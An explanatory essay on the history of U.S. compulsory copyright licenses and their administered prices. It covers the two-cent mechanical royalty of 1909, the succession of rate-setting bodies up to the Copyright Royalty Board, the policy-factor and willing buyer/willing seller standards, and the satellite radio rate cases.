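# What a century of compulsory licensing shows about regulators pricing fast-changing technology

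## Compulsory licenses and the bodies that set their prices

A compulsory license lets someone use a protected work without the owner's consent, for a price that a public authority sets. American lawyers also call it a statutory license. Ordinarily, the copyright owner alone decides how others may use a work, as Peters (2002), then Register of Copyrights and head of the U.S. Copyright Office, explained to Congress in *Statement of Marybeth Peters*. Anyone else needs the owner's permission, a statutory license or an exception that makes the use free.

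Congress created the first American compulsory copyright license in 1909, for player-piano rolls and phonograph records. It later added licenses for cable and satellite television, public broadcasting and internet radio. Ordinary bargaining cannot set the price of these licenses, because the user may go ahead whether or not the owner likes the terms. A public authority has to set it instead, and the result is called an administered price. For more than a century, Congress, a tribunal, panels of arbitrators and specialist judges have set prices for music and broadcasts while the technology kept changing. Ruwe (2025), one of the three judges who now set the rates, wrote a history of this work, *Past and Present Copyright Tribunals for Setting Royalties in the United States*, with readers seeking licensing arrangements for artificial intelligence in mind.

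### One song, two copyrights

Recorded music contains two works in law. The musical work is the composition, including any lyrics. The sound recording is one performance of that composition, fixed on a disc or in a file. Different people usually control the two works, with a music publisher acting for the songwriter and a record label for the performer.

The Congressional Research Service's *Money for Something* (2018) illustrates the difference between controlling a recording and controlling the song itself. In 2014 Taylor Swift and her label withdrew her music from the streaming service Spotify. Listeners could still hear her album *1989* there, in a version that the singer Ryan Adams recorded in 2015. Swift controlled her own recordings but could not stop others from recording her songs, because once a recording of a song has gone on sale, anyone may make another by paying a fixed royalty.

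No compulsory license applies to a song until its first recording is released, and the songwriter may withhold the song until then. After that, a label that puts the song on a record or sells it as a download owes the publisher a mechanical royalty, the payment for copying a song. The name comes from the "mechanical" reproduction of music by piano rolls. For 2027 the rate is 13.6 cents or 2.62 cents per minute of playing time, whichever is greater, according to Newsroom America's *US Copyright Royalty Judges Announce 3.9% Cost-of-Living Increase* (2026).

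An FM station that plays the song owes a performance royalty, the payment for playing music to the public, to the songwriter and publisher only. The singer and the label receive none of it, because Congress reasoned in 1995, in effect, that airplay sells records. The station pays through societies that license whole catalogs at once. Two of them, ASCAP and BMI, have operated under antitrust settlements since 1941, and a federal court in New York sets a reasonable fee if talks break down. Two others, SESAC and Global Music Rights, generally negotiate with no court to set the fee. For college radio, however, the judges set their price, which is $213 per station for 2027.

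On internet radio, where the listener cannot pick the next song, the label and performers collect a performance royalty at a regulated rate. They also collect one from on-demand services, but the service must negotiate a license with the label, which may refuse. This is how Taylor Swift could pull her music from Spotify. An on-demand play therefore triggers payments under three regimes. The label's share is set by a negotiated contract. The songwriter's mechanical royalty is set by a regulated formula based on the service's revenue or its spending on content. The songwriter's performance royalty comes through licensing societies, some of which a court supervises.

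### Why Congress takes away the owner's veto

The most common justification for compulsory licenses is the cost of finding and bargaining with many owners. The Copyright Royalty Board (2026), the three-judge body to which Ruwe belongs, describes the licenses as a way to use multiple works without a separate license from each owner. PolicyRisk's *Copyright Office Keeps Music Royalty Collectives in Place* (2026) reports that the collective that handles mechanical royalties for streaming has over 80,000 members, too many for a streaming service to negotiate with one at a time, and holds ownership data on more than 53 million works.

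Users of a compulsory license may still have to find the owners. Until the Music Modernization Act of 2018, a service using the mechanical license had to give notice song by song, and several songwriters and publishers sued streaming companies for making little effort to locate them. For digital services, the Act replaced this requirement with a blanket license covering all songs and a central collective that matches money to owners. The U.S. Copyright Office (2026) decided in June to keep the current collective.

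Voluntary licensing can also reduce bargaining costs. ASCAP sells blanket licenses with its members' consent. Jukebox operators, who had a compulsory license under the 1976 Copyright Act, reached enough private agreements by 1990 for Congress to do without it. But an organization large enough to reduce those costs can also dictate terms, and the government ended up having a court set disputed prices for ASCAP and BMI.

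The original motive for compulsory licensing was fear of monopoly. By 1909, members of Congress had heard that the Aeolian Company, a large maker of player pianos, was buying exclusive rights from music publishers. Aeolian's rolls did not fit its competitors' instruments, so a household that wanted popular songs would have had to buy an Aeolian piano. A compulsory license let every manufacturer copy a song once one of them had released it.

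Another reason for compulsory licensing is to give new media access to works, and Congress has applied it selectively. When Congress gave record labels a right to performance royalties from digital services in 1995, songwriters and publishers worried that labels would refuse to license some outlets and so cut off songwriters' income. Congress responded by creating a compulsory license for certain subscription services, which it extended to internet radio in 1998. It excluded on-demand services because the Senate Judiciary Committee thought they were the most likely to reduce record sales.

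Most of these licenses still let the owner and user negotiate their own deal. But the user can always fall back on the regulated price, so that price acts as a ceiling on what the owner can charge, as the Congressional Research Service notes of the mechanical license.

The main licenses now in force are these. The section numbers refer to the Copyright Act, and "CRB" is the Copyright Royalty Board.

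| Section | Use covered | Who pays | Who sets the rate now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | Retransmission of broadcast television by cable | Cable systems | Congress, in the statute; the CRB may adjust within narrow limits |
| 114 | Playing sound recordings on internet radio, satellite radio and subscription music channels | Webcasters, satellite radio, music channels | CRB |
| 115 | Copying and distributing songs on records, downloads and on-demand streams | Record labels, streaming services | CRB |
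| 118 | Music and visual art in noncommercial broadcasting | Public and college broadcasters | CRB |
| 119 | Retransmission of distant broadcast television by satellite | Satellite carriers | CRB |

A companion license in section 112 covers the server copies a webcaster needs to transmit. The Act also requires the manufacturer or importer of digital audio recording devices and blank media to pay a royalty on them. Cable, satellite and device royalties go first to the Copyright Office, and the CRB settles any dispute over how to divide them.

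### Four rate-setters in a century

For nearly seventy years, Congress alone set the rates. The 1909 Act set a rate of two cents a copy, which stayed in place until 1978. By 1976 legislators thought a rate fixed by statute was inflexible and unfair to songwriters, and they were about to add licenses for cable, jukeboxes and public broadcasting that would also need rates.

The Senate planned to have the Register appoint panels of arbitrators whenever a dispute arose. But in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), an election-law case, the Supreme Court held that people who exercise executive functions must be appointed through the procedure in the Constitution. The Register was an employee of the legislative branch, so Congress took the cautious course and set up an independent agency, the Copyright Royalty Tribunal, with five commissioners whom the President appointed.

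The Tribunal had too little to do, and its own chairman urged Congress to abolish it in 1981. The House Judiciary Committee's *Copyright Royalty Tribunal Reform Act of 1993* (1993) reports 390 days of hearings from 1978 to 1992, an average of 26 a year. They were unevenly spread, with 75 days in 1980 and none in 1979 or 1992. The commissioners held hearings on the mechanical license in only one of the fifteen years. These counts leave out their work between hearings, as the committee conceded, and Congress caused some of the idleness itself. Even the bill that abolished the Tribunal allowed petitions to change the mechanical rate only in 1997 and every tenth year after that. Still, full-time salaries were hard to defend with so few hearings. Congress cut the number of commissioners to three in 1990 and closed the Tribunal at the end of 1993.

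Congress then went back to the Senate's old idea of three arbitrators who would sit for one case and disband, paid by the parties. To satisfy *Buckley*, Congress had the Librarian of Congress, a presidential appointee, choose two of the arbitrators, who picked the third, and let the Librarian reject a panel's report if it was arbitrary or contrary to law.

Arbitration panels saved on salaries but little else. Arbitrators charged $200 to $400 an hour. Peters testified that their fees alone in the first internet radio case exceeded the Tribunal's entire budget for its last year, and that some interested parties could not afford to take part in rate cases at all. No panel's decision bound the next, so a disappointed party had reason to try again with a different one. The committee in 1993 had expected arbitrators with considerable experience in copyright or communications, but people with that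 experience usually had a conflict of interest. Of nine reports that reached the Librarian, only three were acceptable.

Peters was hardly a neutral witness, since her own office reviewed the reports and she wanted permanent decision-makers placed within it. But she also thought the panels' decisions were better than the Tribunal's, and according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Report 108-408*, all the witnesses agreed that the system was dysfunctional.

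President Bush signed the law replacing the panels in November 2004, and it took effect the following year. According to Jeweler (2004), in *The Copyright Royalty and Distribution Reform Act of 2004*, three full-time judges took over from the panels, and their salaries became a public expense. Congress had returned to something like the Tribunal, which it had abolished for having too little work. There was now more work because the digital licenses of 1995 and 1998 brought new cases, and most rates now come up for renewal every five years. The 2004 Act also lets the Register give the judges other duties when they have no cases.

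### The Copyright Royalty Board and its procedure

The Librarian of Congress appoints the three Copyright Royalty Judges after consulting the Register of Copyrights. They serve staggered six-year terms and may be reappointed. The governing chapter of the Copyright Act, which the U.S. Copyright Office publishes as *Proceedings by Copyright Royalty Judges*, requires all three to be lawyers with at least seven years' experience. The chief judge must have five years' experience in adjudication, arbitration or trials. Of the other two, one must know copyright law well and the other economics. As of December 2026, David Strickler holds the economics seat, Ruwe holds the copyright seat, and Trevor Jefferson is interim chief following a retirement.

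The judges have full independence in setting rates, but they must refer any novel and material question of copyright law to the Register and follow her answer if it arrives on time. Who is Register therefore matters to the Board, and the post has been in dispute. Roll Call's *Supreme Court says Library of Congress official can stay in job* (2026) reported in June that the Supreme Court had allowed Shira Perlmutter to continue as Register.

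A rate case begins with a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. For a scheduled renewal, the notice appears by January 5 of a year set by statute. Anyone with a significant interest then has 30 days to petition to take part, for a fee of $150. The parties then have three months to negotiate. If they settle, then or later, the judges invite comments and may adopt the settlement as the rate for every user of the license, including businesses that were not party to it. The judges may decline to impose it on those businesses if a participant objects and the judges find that it does not provide a reasonable basis for a rate.

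If the participants do not settle, each files its written case, with testimony and exhibits, four to five months after negotiations close. Discovery, the stage at which parties demand documents from one another, begins only after that and lasts 60 days. Each side, those who would receive royalties and those who would pay them, may question ten witnesses under oath and send 25 written questions in total. Ruwe points out that ordinary civil litigation does not require parties to file their full case before discovery, and that the judges cannot waive several of these rules even if everyone agrees.

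The restrictions matter because companies know far more than any price regulator does about their own costs, revenue and plans. A participant may ask an opponent only for documents directly related to what the opponent chose to file. Congress once provided a wider right to request other relevant information, but that right does not apply to cases scheduled to start after 2010. The judges can still issue a subpoena where a gap in the evidence would substantially impair their decision. Otherwise, a company has considerable influence over what its opponents can see, because it can leave material out of its own case.

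After discovery, the parties have a 21-day period in which to hold a settlement conference without the judges. If that fails too, the judges generally hold a hearing with live witnesses. They decide by majority vote, applying a legal standard that has differed from one license to another. Their decision is due within 11 months of the conference period and at least 15 days before the old rates expire. If it is late, users keep paying the old rates and make up the difference afterwards. In March 2026 the Copyright Royalty Board (2026) announced several sets of webcasting rates for a rate period that had begun on January 1. A month earlier, the judges had scheduled extra closing arguments in the webcasting case because the interim chief judge had joined the bench after the original arguments (Copyright Royalty Board, 2026).

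A participant has 15 days to ask for a rehearing, which the judges grant only in exceptional cases. The Register has 60 days to correct errors of law, and her corrections bind the judges in later cases. The judges may later amend the determination's terms if unforeseen circumstances would keep the terms from being carried out, but the statute bars them from amending the rates for this reason. Some rates rise automatically with consumer prices between cases, which is how the mechanical royalty reached 13.6 cents. Rates do not adjust automatically to changes in the technology or the business.

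A participant bound by the Board's decision may appeal to the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia Circuit within 30 days of publication. In September 2026 the court threw out the Board's division of cable royalties for 2014 to 2017 and faulted the last step of the allocation, as Law360's *DC Circ. Says Copyright Board Must Explain Allocations* reported. A month earlier, however, the court found that it had no jurisdiction over a music service's challenge to the Board's non-binding interpretation of certain licensing requirements, according to Mealey's *D.C. Circuit* (2026). It left a trial judge to decide how much weight, if any, the interpretation deserved.

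## A price written into law: two cents a song from 1909 to 1978

A player piano plays from a roll of perforated paper, sounding a note when a hole passes over an air duct. In 1902 Americans had 70,000 to 75,000 of these instruments, and manufacturers made 1 million to 1.5 million rolls. The manufacturers generally owed songwriters nothing, because the copyright statute of the time gave composers control over copying, and the lower courts that had considered the question had held that a roll or a phonograph cylinder was not a copy.

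The White-Smith company, which owned the songs "Little Cotton Dolly" and "Kentucky Babe," sued a player-piano company that sold rolls of both. White-Smith lost in the U.S. Supreme Court in *White-Smith Music Publishing Company v. Apollo Company* (1908). The Court defined a copy of a composition as "a written or printed record of it in intelligible notation." Even professional roll makers could not read the rolls as music, so the Court treated a roll as part of a machine. It accepted that manufacturers might be using music without paying for it, but left that problem to Congress. Justice Holmes agreed with the result but thought anything that mechanically reproduced the composer's arrangement of sounds should count as a copy. The same reasoning protected record companies, and The Talking Machine World's *Decision in Famous Copyright Suit* (1908) described the ruling as very important to them.

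The Aeolian Company, itself a roll manufacturer, had backed the publisher's side. Harry Henn, a Cornell law professor, explained the arrangement in a 1956 study for the Copyright Office, printed in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Copyright Law Revision* (1960). Aeolian had agreed to take the case to the Supreme Court, and in return dozens of leading publishers gave it exclusive, long-term rights to make rolls of their music. If White-Smith had won, every roll would have needed permission, and Aeolian would already have had permission for much of the music. A second set of contracts would apply if Congress created the right instead.

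How close Aeolian was to a monopoly is uncertain. Witnesses before Congress disagreed about whether the first contracts would survive a defeat in court. White-Smith's treasurer said that rival manufacturers had greatly exaggerated the threat in order to avoid paying anything, though he regretted that Aeolian had never appeared at the hearings to answer them.

### The bargain of 1909

Congress had been considering bills to give composers full control since 1906. The composers John Philip Sousa and Victor Herbert complained that manufacturers were using their work without paying. John O'Connell, who spoke for player-piano manufacturers before Congress and for Apollo in court, replied that his clients would accept paying composers if every manufacturer could use the music. After the Supreme Court ruled, the chairman of the Senate patents committee told the interested groups to work out a bill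 among themselves. They settled on a universal royalty of two cents a copy, although the phonograph companies thought this was too much for cheap records.

Congress considered several ways to set the royalty before choosing a flat sum. According to Henn, one bill of 1908 would have let later users pay the lowest royalty the owner had accepted from anyone else for the same class of instrument. Others would have set the royalty at ten percent of the retail price and required manufacturers to put a royalty stamp on every roll or record. Another would have set it at two cents, or one cent for small discs. In January 1909 Representative Washburn proposed five percent of what the manufacturer received. The bill that passed replaced his percentage with a flat two cents, which legislators considered equivalent at the prices of the day. That implies a manufacturer's price of about 40 cents.

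The House passed the bill in the last days of the session, the Senate rushed it through at night, and the President signed it on March 4. Seventeen years later Washburn called the royalty clause a "makeshift," without which there would have been no copyright law in 1909. Manufacturers got access to every song that anyone had recorded, and composers got a right they had just failed to win in court. But two cents equaled five percent only as long as a record cost 40 cents. A percentage royalty would have risen or fallen with the price of records, but Congress had fixed the royalty at two cents.

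### Why nobody changed the number

Only another act of Congress could change the two-cent rate, and Congress did not take up the question until 1925. Even then, the parties argued mainly about whether to have a compulsory license at all. At the request of the Authors' League, the Register of Copyrights had drafted a bill that left the license out. Nathan Burkan of ASCAP supported the bill and told the committee that record companies reported the records they sold instead of those they made, deducted ten percent for breakage, and in some cases went bankrupt before they paid. The manufacturers said they had paid $2 million in royalties in 1924 on $50 million of business. That is four percent, not far from what Congress had intended, although the manufacturers supplied both figures and total business is not quite the same base as the manufacturer's price.

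Several bills between 1926 and 1928 would have kept access open while letting owners set their own prices, in contracts filed at the Copyright Office. One reached the House calendar, but none became law. Wider attempts at revision went on until 1940, and the U.S. Copyright Office's *Register's Report on the General Revision of the U.S. Copyright Law* (1961) attributes their failure to disputes among private interests, particularly over the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty. The House passed one bill in 1931, and the Senate passed a completely different one in 1935. A change in the price of a song had to wait for agreement on the rest of copyright law.

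Burkan believed that the license was unconstitutional, but he explained in 1926 why composers had never challenged it in court. He thought that if a court struck out the license, the whole Act would be invalid too, and composers would be back where they were before 1909. He also feared that the manufacturers would boycott anyone who sued.

Private contracts relaxed some of the statute's terms. By the 1950s most record companies used the compulsory license only as a last resort and instead signed standard forms with the publishers' agent. These let them account quarterly instead of monthly and, on the form for records released at several speeds, pay only for records they sold. That form also charged less than two cents a song on cheaper records. The full rate applied to an LP only if its suggested retail price was above $3.

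These forms also carried the two-cent price over to new formats. The 1909 Act set a royalty of two cents for each "part" of a mechanical instrument but did not define the word. On an LP, a "part" could have meant the disc, each side or each song. The trade settled on two cents per song per side. Henn found that nobody had ever litigated whether the license covered LPs or tapes, and he thought the mere possibility that it did had encouraged companies to negotiate at similar rates.

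### Two cents as a ceiling

Record companies could fall back on the statutory rate, so publishers could not get more than two cents for a song that had already been recorded, but they could accept less. They sometimes gave a discount to the first company to record a song, because it was taking a chance on an untested one, and many publishers wanted each song recorded as often as possible.

It is harder to tell how far the ceiling held prices down, but piano rolls with printed lyrics give some evidence. A court had ruled that the license covered the tune but not the words. By the 1920s, rolls without words were becoming unsalable, and publishers usually asked for at least ten cents per roll for the lyrics, five times the regulated price of the tune. These prices are an imperfect measure of what a song was worth, because manufacturers could hardly do without the words and publishers could use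 the lyrics to recover what the ceiling cost them on the music.

The compulsory license did not apply to unpublished songs, which state law protected, so their owners were free to charge more than two cents. Yet Henn noted that royalty scales tended to be the same for unpublished songs as for published ones. Perhaps two cents was close to what record companies would have paid anyway, but it is at least as likely that the trade had grown used to the regulated rate and applied it where the law did not require it.

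### What the reform studies found

Congress funded a new set of thirty-four copyright studies from 1955, including Henn's. He thought the situation had changed substantially since 1909, when antitrust enforcement was new and Aeolian's contracts looked like a serious threat, but the industry had by then relied on the license for almost fifty years. He did not say what the price should be, but he thought it was worth re-examining because money bought less, records had become longer and manufacturers charged more for them. His alternatives were much like those of 1908, plus a charge per minute and an agency or court to set the rate.

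The experts the Copyright Office consulted disagreed about the license, and the Senate Judiciary Committee printed their letters with the study. Herman Finkelstein, ASCAP's lawyer, argued that the license reduced competition because every company recorded the same few hits, and a small label that discovered one soon faced a version by a bigger star on a bigger label. Joseph Dubin feared that the old monopoly problem would return without the license. George Frost, who was writing a study of patents for the Senate, replied that antitrust law could deal with a real monopoly, and called the flat two cents "anachronistic, discriminatory, and unfair." Edward Sargoy, who had no client in the matter, was inclined to agree with the critics but asked whether the public might end up hearing a show's hit songs only from Elvis Presley.

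In 1961 the U.S. Copyright Office recommended abolishing the license after a year's delay, which would give publishers and record companies time to negotiate new contracts. Congress kept the license. The 1976 Act, whose original wording Justia reproduces, raised the royalty to 2.75 cents a song or half a cent per minute of playing time, whichever was larger, so the per-minute rate applied to songs longer than five and a half minutes. One of the standard forms publishers used in the 1950s had a similar rule, charging a quarter of a cent per minute for long compositions, with a minimum of two cents.

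### What two cents would have had to become

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' consumer price index starts in 1913, four years after the Act. It averaged 9.9 in that year and 60.6 in 1977, the last full year of the old rate. To buy as much in 1977 as in 1913, the royalty would have had to be

2 cents × 60.6 ÷ 9.9 = 12.2 cents.

The same calculation gives 68.2 cents with the index of 337.511 that the Copyright Royalty Board used in November 2026. The table shows the actual rate and the inflation-adjusted rate. All the index figures except the last are annual averages.

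| Year | Rate per song (cents) | Consumer price index | Two cents of 1913, adjusted (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1913 | 2 | 9.9 | 2 |
| 1977 | 2 | 60.6 | 12.2 |
| 1978 | 2.75 | 65.2 | 13.2 |
| 1981 | 4 | 90.9 | 18.4 |
| 2006 | 9.1 | 201.6 | 40.7 |
| 2026 | 13.1 | 337.5 | 68.2 |

By this measure the royalty had lost five-sixths of its value by 1977, and the 1978 increase restored very little of it. But this measure is based on the assumption that the price of a recorded song should keep pace with the price of bread and rent, and it did not keep pace.

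A 1956 LP that sold for just over $3 and held twelve songs would have earned the publishers 24 cents at two cents a song, or eight percent of the retail price. An inflation-adjusted rate would have been about 5.5 cents a song, or 66 cents for the disc, which is 22 percent. Washburn's five percent would have come to 15 cents, or 1.25 cents a song, even if it were applied to the retail price instead of the lower price that the manufacturer received. The frozen rate on this record was less than half the inflation-adjusted rate, but it was still more than the share of the price that Congress had set out to give composers, because the LP had made each song cheaper to buy.

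### From 2.75 cents to an indexed rate

After 1978, Congress was no longer the only body that could change the price. The Copyright Royalty Tribunal raised it to 4 cents in 1981, and further increases brought it to 9.1 cents in 2006. It stayed there through 2022 while consumer prices rose by almost half, repeating the old freeze on a smaller scale under a system designed to prevent one. The rate rose to 12 cents in 2023, after the Copyright Royalty Judges refused a settlement that would have kept it at 9.1, and it has risen with consumer prices since. It was 12.7 cents in 2025, according to Hypebot's *New 2026 US Mechanical Royalty Rates Set*, and 13.1 cents in 2026.

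The formula appears in the Copyright Royalty Board's *Cost of Living Adjustment to Royalty Rates and Terms* (2025). The judges multiply 12 cents by the latest consumer price index published before December 1 and divide by 298.012, the index published in November 2022. They then round to the nearest tenth of a cent. For 2027, with the index that Newsroom America reports, the calculation is

12 cents × 337.511 ÷ 298.012 = 13.59 cents, rounded to 13.6.

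The same method raises the charge per minute from 2.31 cents to 2.62. Because the rule counts a fraction of a minute as a whole one, this charge exceeds the charge per song for any recording longer than five minutes. The judges calculate from the 2022 base every year, so rounding errors do not build up. The formula needs only an index, with no hearing or evidence from the parties. In 2025, a lapse in government funding kept the Bureau from collecting its October prices, so the judges used the index published on October 24.

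Indexation corrects for changes in the value of money. If the 9.1-cent rate of 2006 had been indexed, it would have reached about 13.5 cents by November 2022. The judges started the new formula from 12 cents, so each annual adjustment preserves the purchasing power that 12 cents had in 2022 but does not restore what was lost before then. If 12 cents was too low or too high, the indexed rate will be wrong by the same proportion every year.

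The formula also doesn't respond to changes in the product, the cost of making it or the demand for it. A download costs almost nothing to copy and a vinyl record has to be pressed and shipped, but the royalty is 13.6 cents a song on either. If listeners switch from buying copies to streaming, which has its own rates, the royalty on each copy still rises with inflation. An index of household prices would not have reflected the arrival of the LP either. The judges need a new case to change the 12 cents itself or the unit it applies to. They have opened one for 2028 to 2032, and PolicyRisk's *Copyright Board Tunes Up Music Royalties for 2028-2032* (2025) gives January 30, 2026 as the deadline for joining it.

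## The legal standards that define a fair rate

Congress gave the rate-setting bodies two legal standards for choosing the initial price, which an index can then adjust from year to year. Under the policy-factor standard of 1976, they had to pursue four public objectives. Under the willing buyer/willing seller standard, which Congress introduced for digital services in 1998, they had to estimate what the parties would agree to in a market without the compulsory license. The two standards operated side by side for twenty years.

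### Four objectives without a ranking

Congress wrote the policy factors partly to protect the Copyright Royalty Tribunal from a constitutional challenge. The Copyright Royalty Board's *Determination of Rates and Terms*, the judges' first decision on satellite radio, traces their history. In 1975 Ernest Gellhorn, a law professor speaking for copyright users, urged Congress to give the Tribunal firmer guidance than the word "reasonable." The Register doubted that the Constitution required it but thought it wise. Section 801(b)(1) of the Copyright Act accordingly called for reasonable rates that would:

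- (A) maximize the availability of creative works to the public;
- (B) give the owner a fair return and the user a fair income under existing economic conditions;
- (C) reflect what each side contributes to the product in creativity, technology, investment, cost, risk and the opening of new markets;
- (D) minimize disruption to the industries involved and to their usual practices.

Congress did not say which objective should prevail in a conflict. A federal appeals court observed in 1981 that the objectives "pull in opposing directions" and held that it would uphold any rate within a "zone of reasonableness."

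Even a single factor could be hard to interpret. In 1997 an arbitration panel decided that new digital music channels made creative works more available, which favored a low rate. The Librarian of Congress disagreed, because nobody had shown that another way of distributing music caused anyone to create more of it. He thought opening a new distribution channel counted under the third factor instead. He raised the panel's rate from 5 to 6.5 percent of revenue, mainly because he found the panel's use of a private contract arbitrary.

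The larger disagreement was over whether a fair rate meant a market rate, and the record companies argued both sides at different times. In 1967, when the question was what they should pay songwriters, their lawyer Thurman Arnold asked Congress for a rate that secured a reasonable return on investment and divided the rewards of creative work equitably. Robert Nathan, the music publishers' economist, replied that songwriting was nothing like a railroad or other public utility and that its price should be set by bargaining. The Copyright Royalty Board's *Determination of Royalty Rates and Terms for Transmission of Sound Recordings* (2018) traces the origins of the 1976 factors to Arnold's proposal. By 1999 the record companies were collecting royalties from digital services, and their trade association argued unsuccessfully in court that a "reasonable" rate had to start from fair market value.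 Under the policy factors, the judges who set rates could choose a market rate, adjust one, or set a rate unrelated to market evidence.

### The imagined bargain

The willing buyer/willing seller standard narrows that choice. Under section 112, the judges must set the rates that "most clearly represent the fees" a willing buyer and a willing seller would have negotiated. They must also consider whether the service promotes record sales or replaces them, and how much each side contributes in creativity, technology, investment, cost and risk. Both standards therefore take account of relative contributions, but the market standard does not include public access, fair income or disruption as separate factors. A service's inability to pay matters only to the extent that it would have affected the bargain.

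| Use | Section | Standard before the 2018 Act | Standard now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Songs on records, downloads and on-demand streams | 115 | Policy factors | Willing buyer/willing seller |
| Recordings on satellite radio and on subscription music channels operating by July 31, 1998 | 114 | Policy factors | Willing buyer/willing seller |
| Recordings on internet radio and newer subscription channels | 114 | Willing buyer/willing seller | Willing buyer/willing seller |
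| Webcasters' server copies | 112 | Willing buyer/willing seller | Willing buyer/willing seller |

The policy factors also governed the jukebox license while it lasted. The standard for subscription music channels depended on the age of the business. In 2006 the Register had to decide what it meant for a service to have existed in 1998, and concluded that the law referred to the company operating it.

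### Satellite radio, from 6 percent to 15.5

In 2007 XM and Sirius broadcast music and talk by satellite to paying subscribers. They paid labels and performers between 2 and 2.5 percent of revenue under an earlier settlement. SoundExchange, which collects these royalties, asked for 8 percent, rising to 23 percent as the companies gained subscribers. The companies' opening offer was 0.88 percent.

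The judges first looked for a market price. They set the upper limit at about 13 percent, based on what on-demand subscription services paid the labels. The lower limit was the 2.35 percent that satellite radio paid for the songs themselves, but the evidence supported a rate near the upper limit. The judges then asked whether the policy factors required a different rate. They thought the first two did not, because an effective market already provided for public access and fair returns. The third might, because satellite radio had to keep spending on satellites, a cost other digital music services did not have.

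The fourth factor, disruption, decided the case. The judges defined disruption as harm that was substantial, immediate, irreversible in the short run and serious enough to threaten the service. They thought a sudden rise to 13 percent could cause such harm because neither company had enough subscribers to be consistently profitable, even before interest, taxes and depreciation. They thought it could also delay satellite launches the companies had planned.

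The judges based the starting rate on what the companies could bear. SoundExchange's own financial analyst had calculated that an average rate of 4 percent would barely delay their profits but that nearly 8 percent would delay them significantly. An XM finance executive testified that 4 percent would require no change of plans. The judges set the rate at 6 percent for 2007 and 2008, then added half a point a year until it reached 8 percent in 2012.

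This decision is the clearest evidence that the standard affects the price, because the judges worked out a market range and then departed from it using the same evidence. The gap between 6 and 13 percent was worth about $147 million a year on the companies' combined 2007 revenue of $2.1 billion, or somewhat less in practice, because royalties didn't apply to all of that revenue. But 13 percent was an upper limit, and judges applying the market standard might have chosen a lower rate.

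SoundExchange asked for a rehearing, partly because XM and Sirius seemed about to merge, but the judges refused in the Copyright Royalty Board's *Order Denying Motion for Rehearing*. The merger approval took effect on July 25, 2008, according to the FCC's *Applications for Consent to the Transfer of Control of Licenses* (2008). The rate that the judges had designed for two struggling competitors now applied to Sirius XM, the only satellite radio company in the country. Sirius XM nearly went bankrupt that year and was profitable by 2010.

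By the second case, the threat of disruption had receded. Sirius and XM together had used $505 million more cash than they generated in 2007, but the merged company expected to generate $700 million in 2012. In the Copyright Royalty Board's *Determination of Rates and Terms for Preexisting Subscription Services* (2013), the judges put the most likely market ceiling at 12 to 13 percent. They deducted nothing for disruption, but lowered the rate to 11 percent because the company had spent about $1.5 billion on satellites in six years. They phased that rate in over five years to limit disruption, even though they had found the risk of it too small to justify a discount.

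In the third case, the judges relied mainly on estimates of what labels lose elsewhere when people listen to satellite radio. They set the rate at 15.5 percent, an increase of almost 41 percent. The head of the labels' trade association still thought the rate was less than music creators deserved, according to Fox Business's *Sirius XM Satellite Radio to Pay Higher Royalty Rate Starting in 2018* (2017).

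| Years | Share of revenue | Source of the rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2007 | 2–2.5% | Private settlement |
| 2007–2012 | 6%, rising to 8% | Judges, under the policy factors |
| 2013–2017 | 9%, rising to 11% | Judges, under the policy factors |
| 2018–2027 | 15.5% | Judges, under the policy factors; Congress extended the rate beyond 2022 |

All three decisions applied the same four factors, yet the rate was 6 percent in 2007 and 15.5 percent eleven years later. The rate set under a standard therefore depends heavily on the evidence and on who weighs it.

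### The change of standard in 2018

The Music Modernization Act replaced the policy factors with the willing buyer/willing seller standard for mechanical royalties and satellite radio. When it became law, the judges were considering on rehearing whether to reduce the satellite rate from 15.5 percent to no lower than 14.7 percent. The Act ended the rehearing and kept the rate at 15.5 percent through 2027, so the first satellite rate under the new standard will be the one for 2028.

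Songwriters and publishers had long believed that the policy factors held mechanical royalties down, and they expected the new standard to raise them. Abowd (2021), in *Something Old, Something New*, tested that expectation by comparing the last streaming case under the policy factors with a webcasting case under the market standard. He found the two proceedings more alike than different. He predicted that the change would favor songwriters on the whole but also widen the range of possible results in both directions. Abowd was an executive at a music publisher, which stood to gain from higher royalties.

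After the first mechanical case under the new standard, Steinmetz's *Stringing Along the Songwriter* found that the Act's songwriter provisions had produced "relatively marginal results" for songwriters' livelihoods. One reason may be that mechanical royalties are a small part of songwriters' income. Abowd puts them at barely $1 for every $3 of performance royalties. At that ratio, a 20 percent rise in mechanical royalties would increase the two combined by only 5 percent. The royalty on records and downloads did rise in 2023, but years of inflation gave the judges a reason to raise it under either standard.

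### Victor's defense of low rates

Most scholars hold that compulsory licenses exist only to save bargaining costs. If so, the regulator should copy the price that a market would have produced if bargaining were easy. Victor (2019), in *Reconceptualizing Compulsory Copyright Licenses*, argues that the music licenses had another purpose, which was to widen access to music. Copyright pays creators by letting owners charge for access, and the charge keeps out some listeners who could have heard an existing song at almost no extra cost. Regulators set rates toward the low end of what market evidence suggested, which let new technologies bring music to more people while still paying the owners something. Victor traces this policy from the player piano to digital radio and thinks lawmakers have forgotten it.

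He also doubts that a market price is a neutral target. Governments have regulated music licensing for so long that a free-market price is hard to find, and he notes that owners have sometimes submitted strategically inflated contracts as evidence in rate cases. If owners also have the market power to demand very high fees, a regulator who copies those fees imposes them on everyone who uses the license.

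The satellite decisions fit Victor's account of the results better than his account of the reasons. The judges gave a new medium a low rate and meant to keep it in business. But they based the discount on the companies' finances and their satellites, and declined to lower the rate to promote public access, the purpose central to Victor's theory. The 1909 royalty is also a weak example of a deliberately low price, because Congress considered two cents equivalent to a five percent royalty.

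Victor, who represented a participant in the streaming case that set mechanical royalties for 2018 to 2022, criticizes the judges there for relying only on supposed market prices. He cites a press report that songwriters' streaming pay would rise by nearly 50 percent, and warns that such rates could make it harder for services to offer free, ad-supported versions. Yet the judges decided that case under the old standard, with its policy factors, so that standard alone could not guarantee the low rates he wants.

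### The objections to a discount

Royalty recipients see a low rate as a subsidy they never agreed to pay. After the first satellite decision, John Simson, who ran SoundExchange, said the standard "forces creators of music to subsidize certain music services," according to Satellite Today's *Copyright Royalty Board Sets Satellite Radio License Fees* (2007). The economist Eisenach similarly complains that Congress intervened in internet radio after webcasters objected to market-based rates, and that the resulting rate was again below market. Whether the satellite discount was a subsidy depends on whether 13 percent was the right price in the first place. Victor would say that the labels' bargaining power inflates such prices, but the judges found no substantial evidence of unfair market power in the contracts they used.

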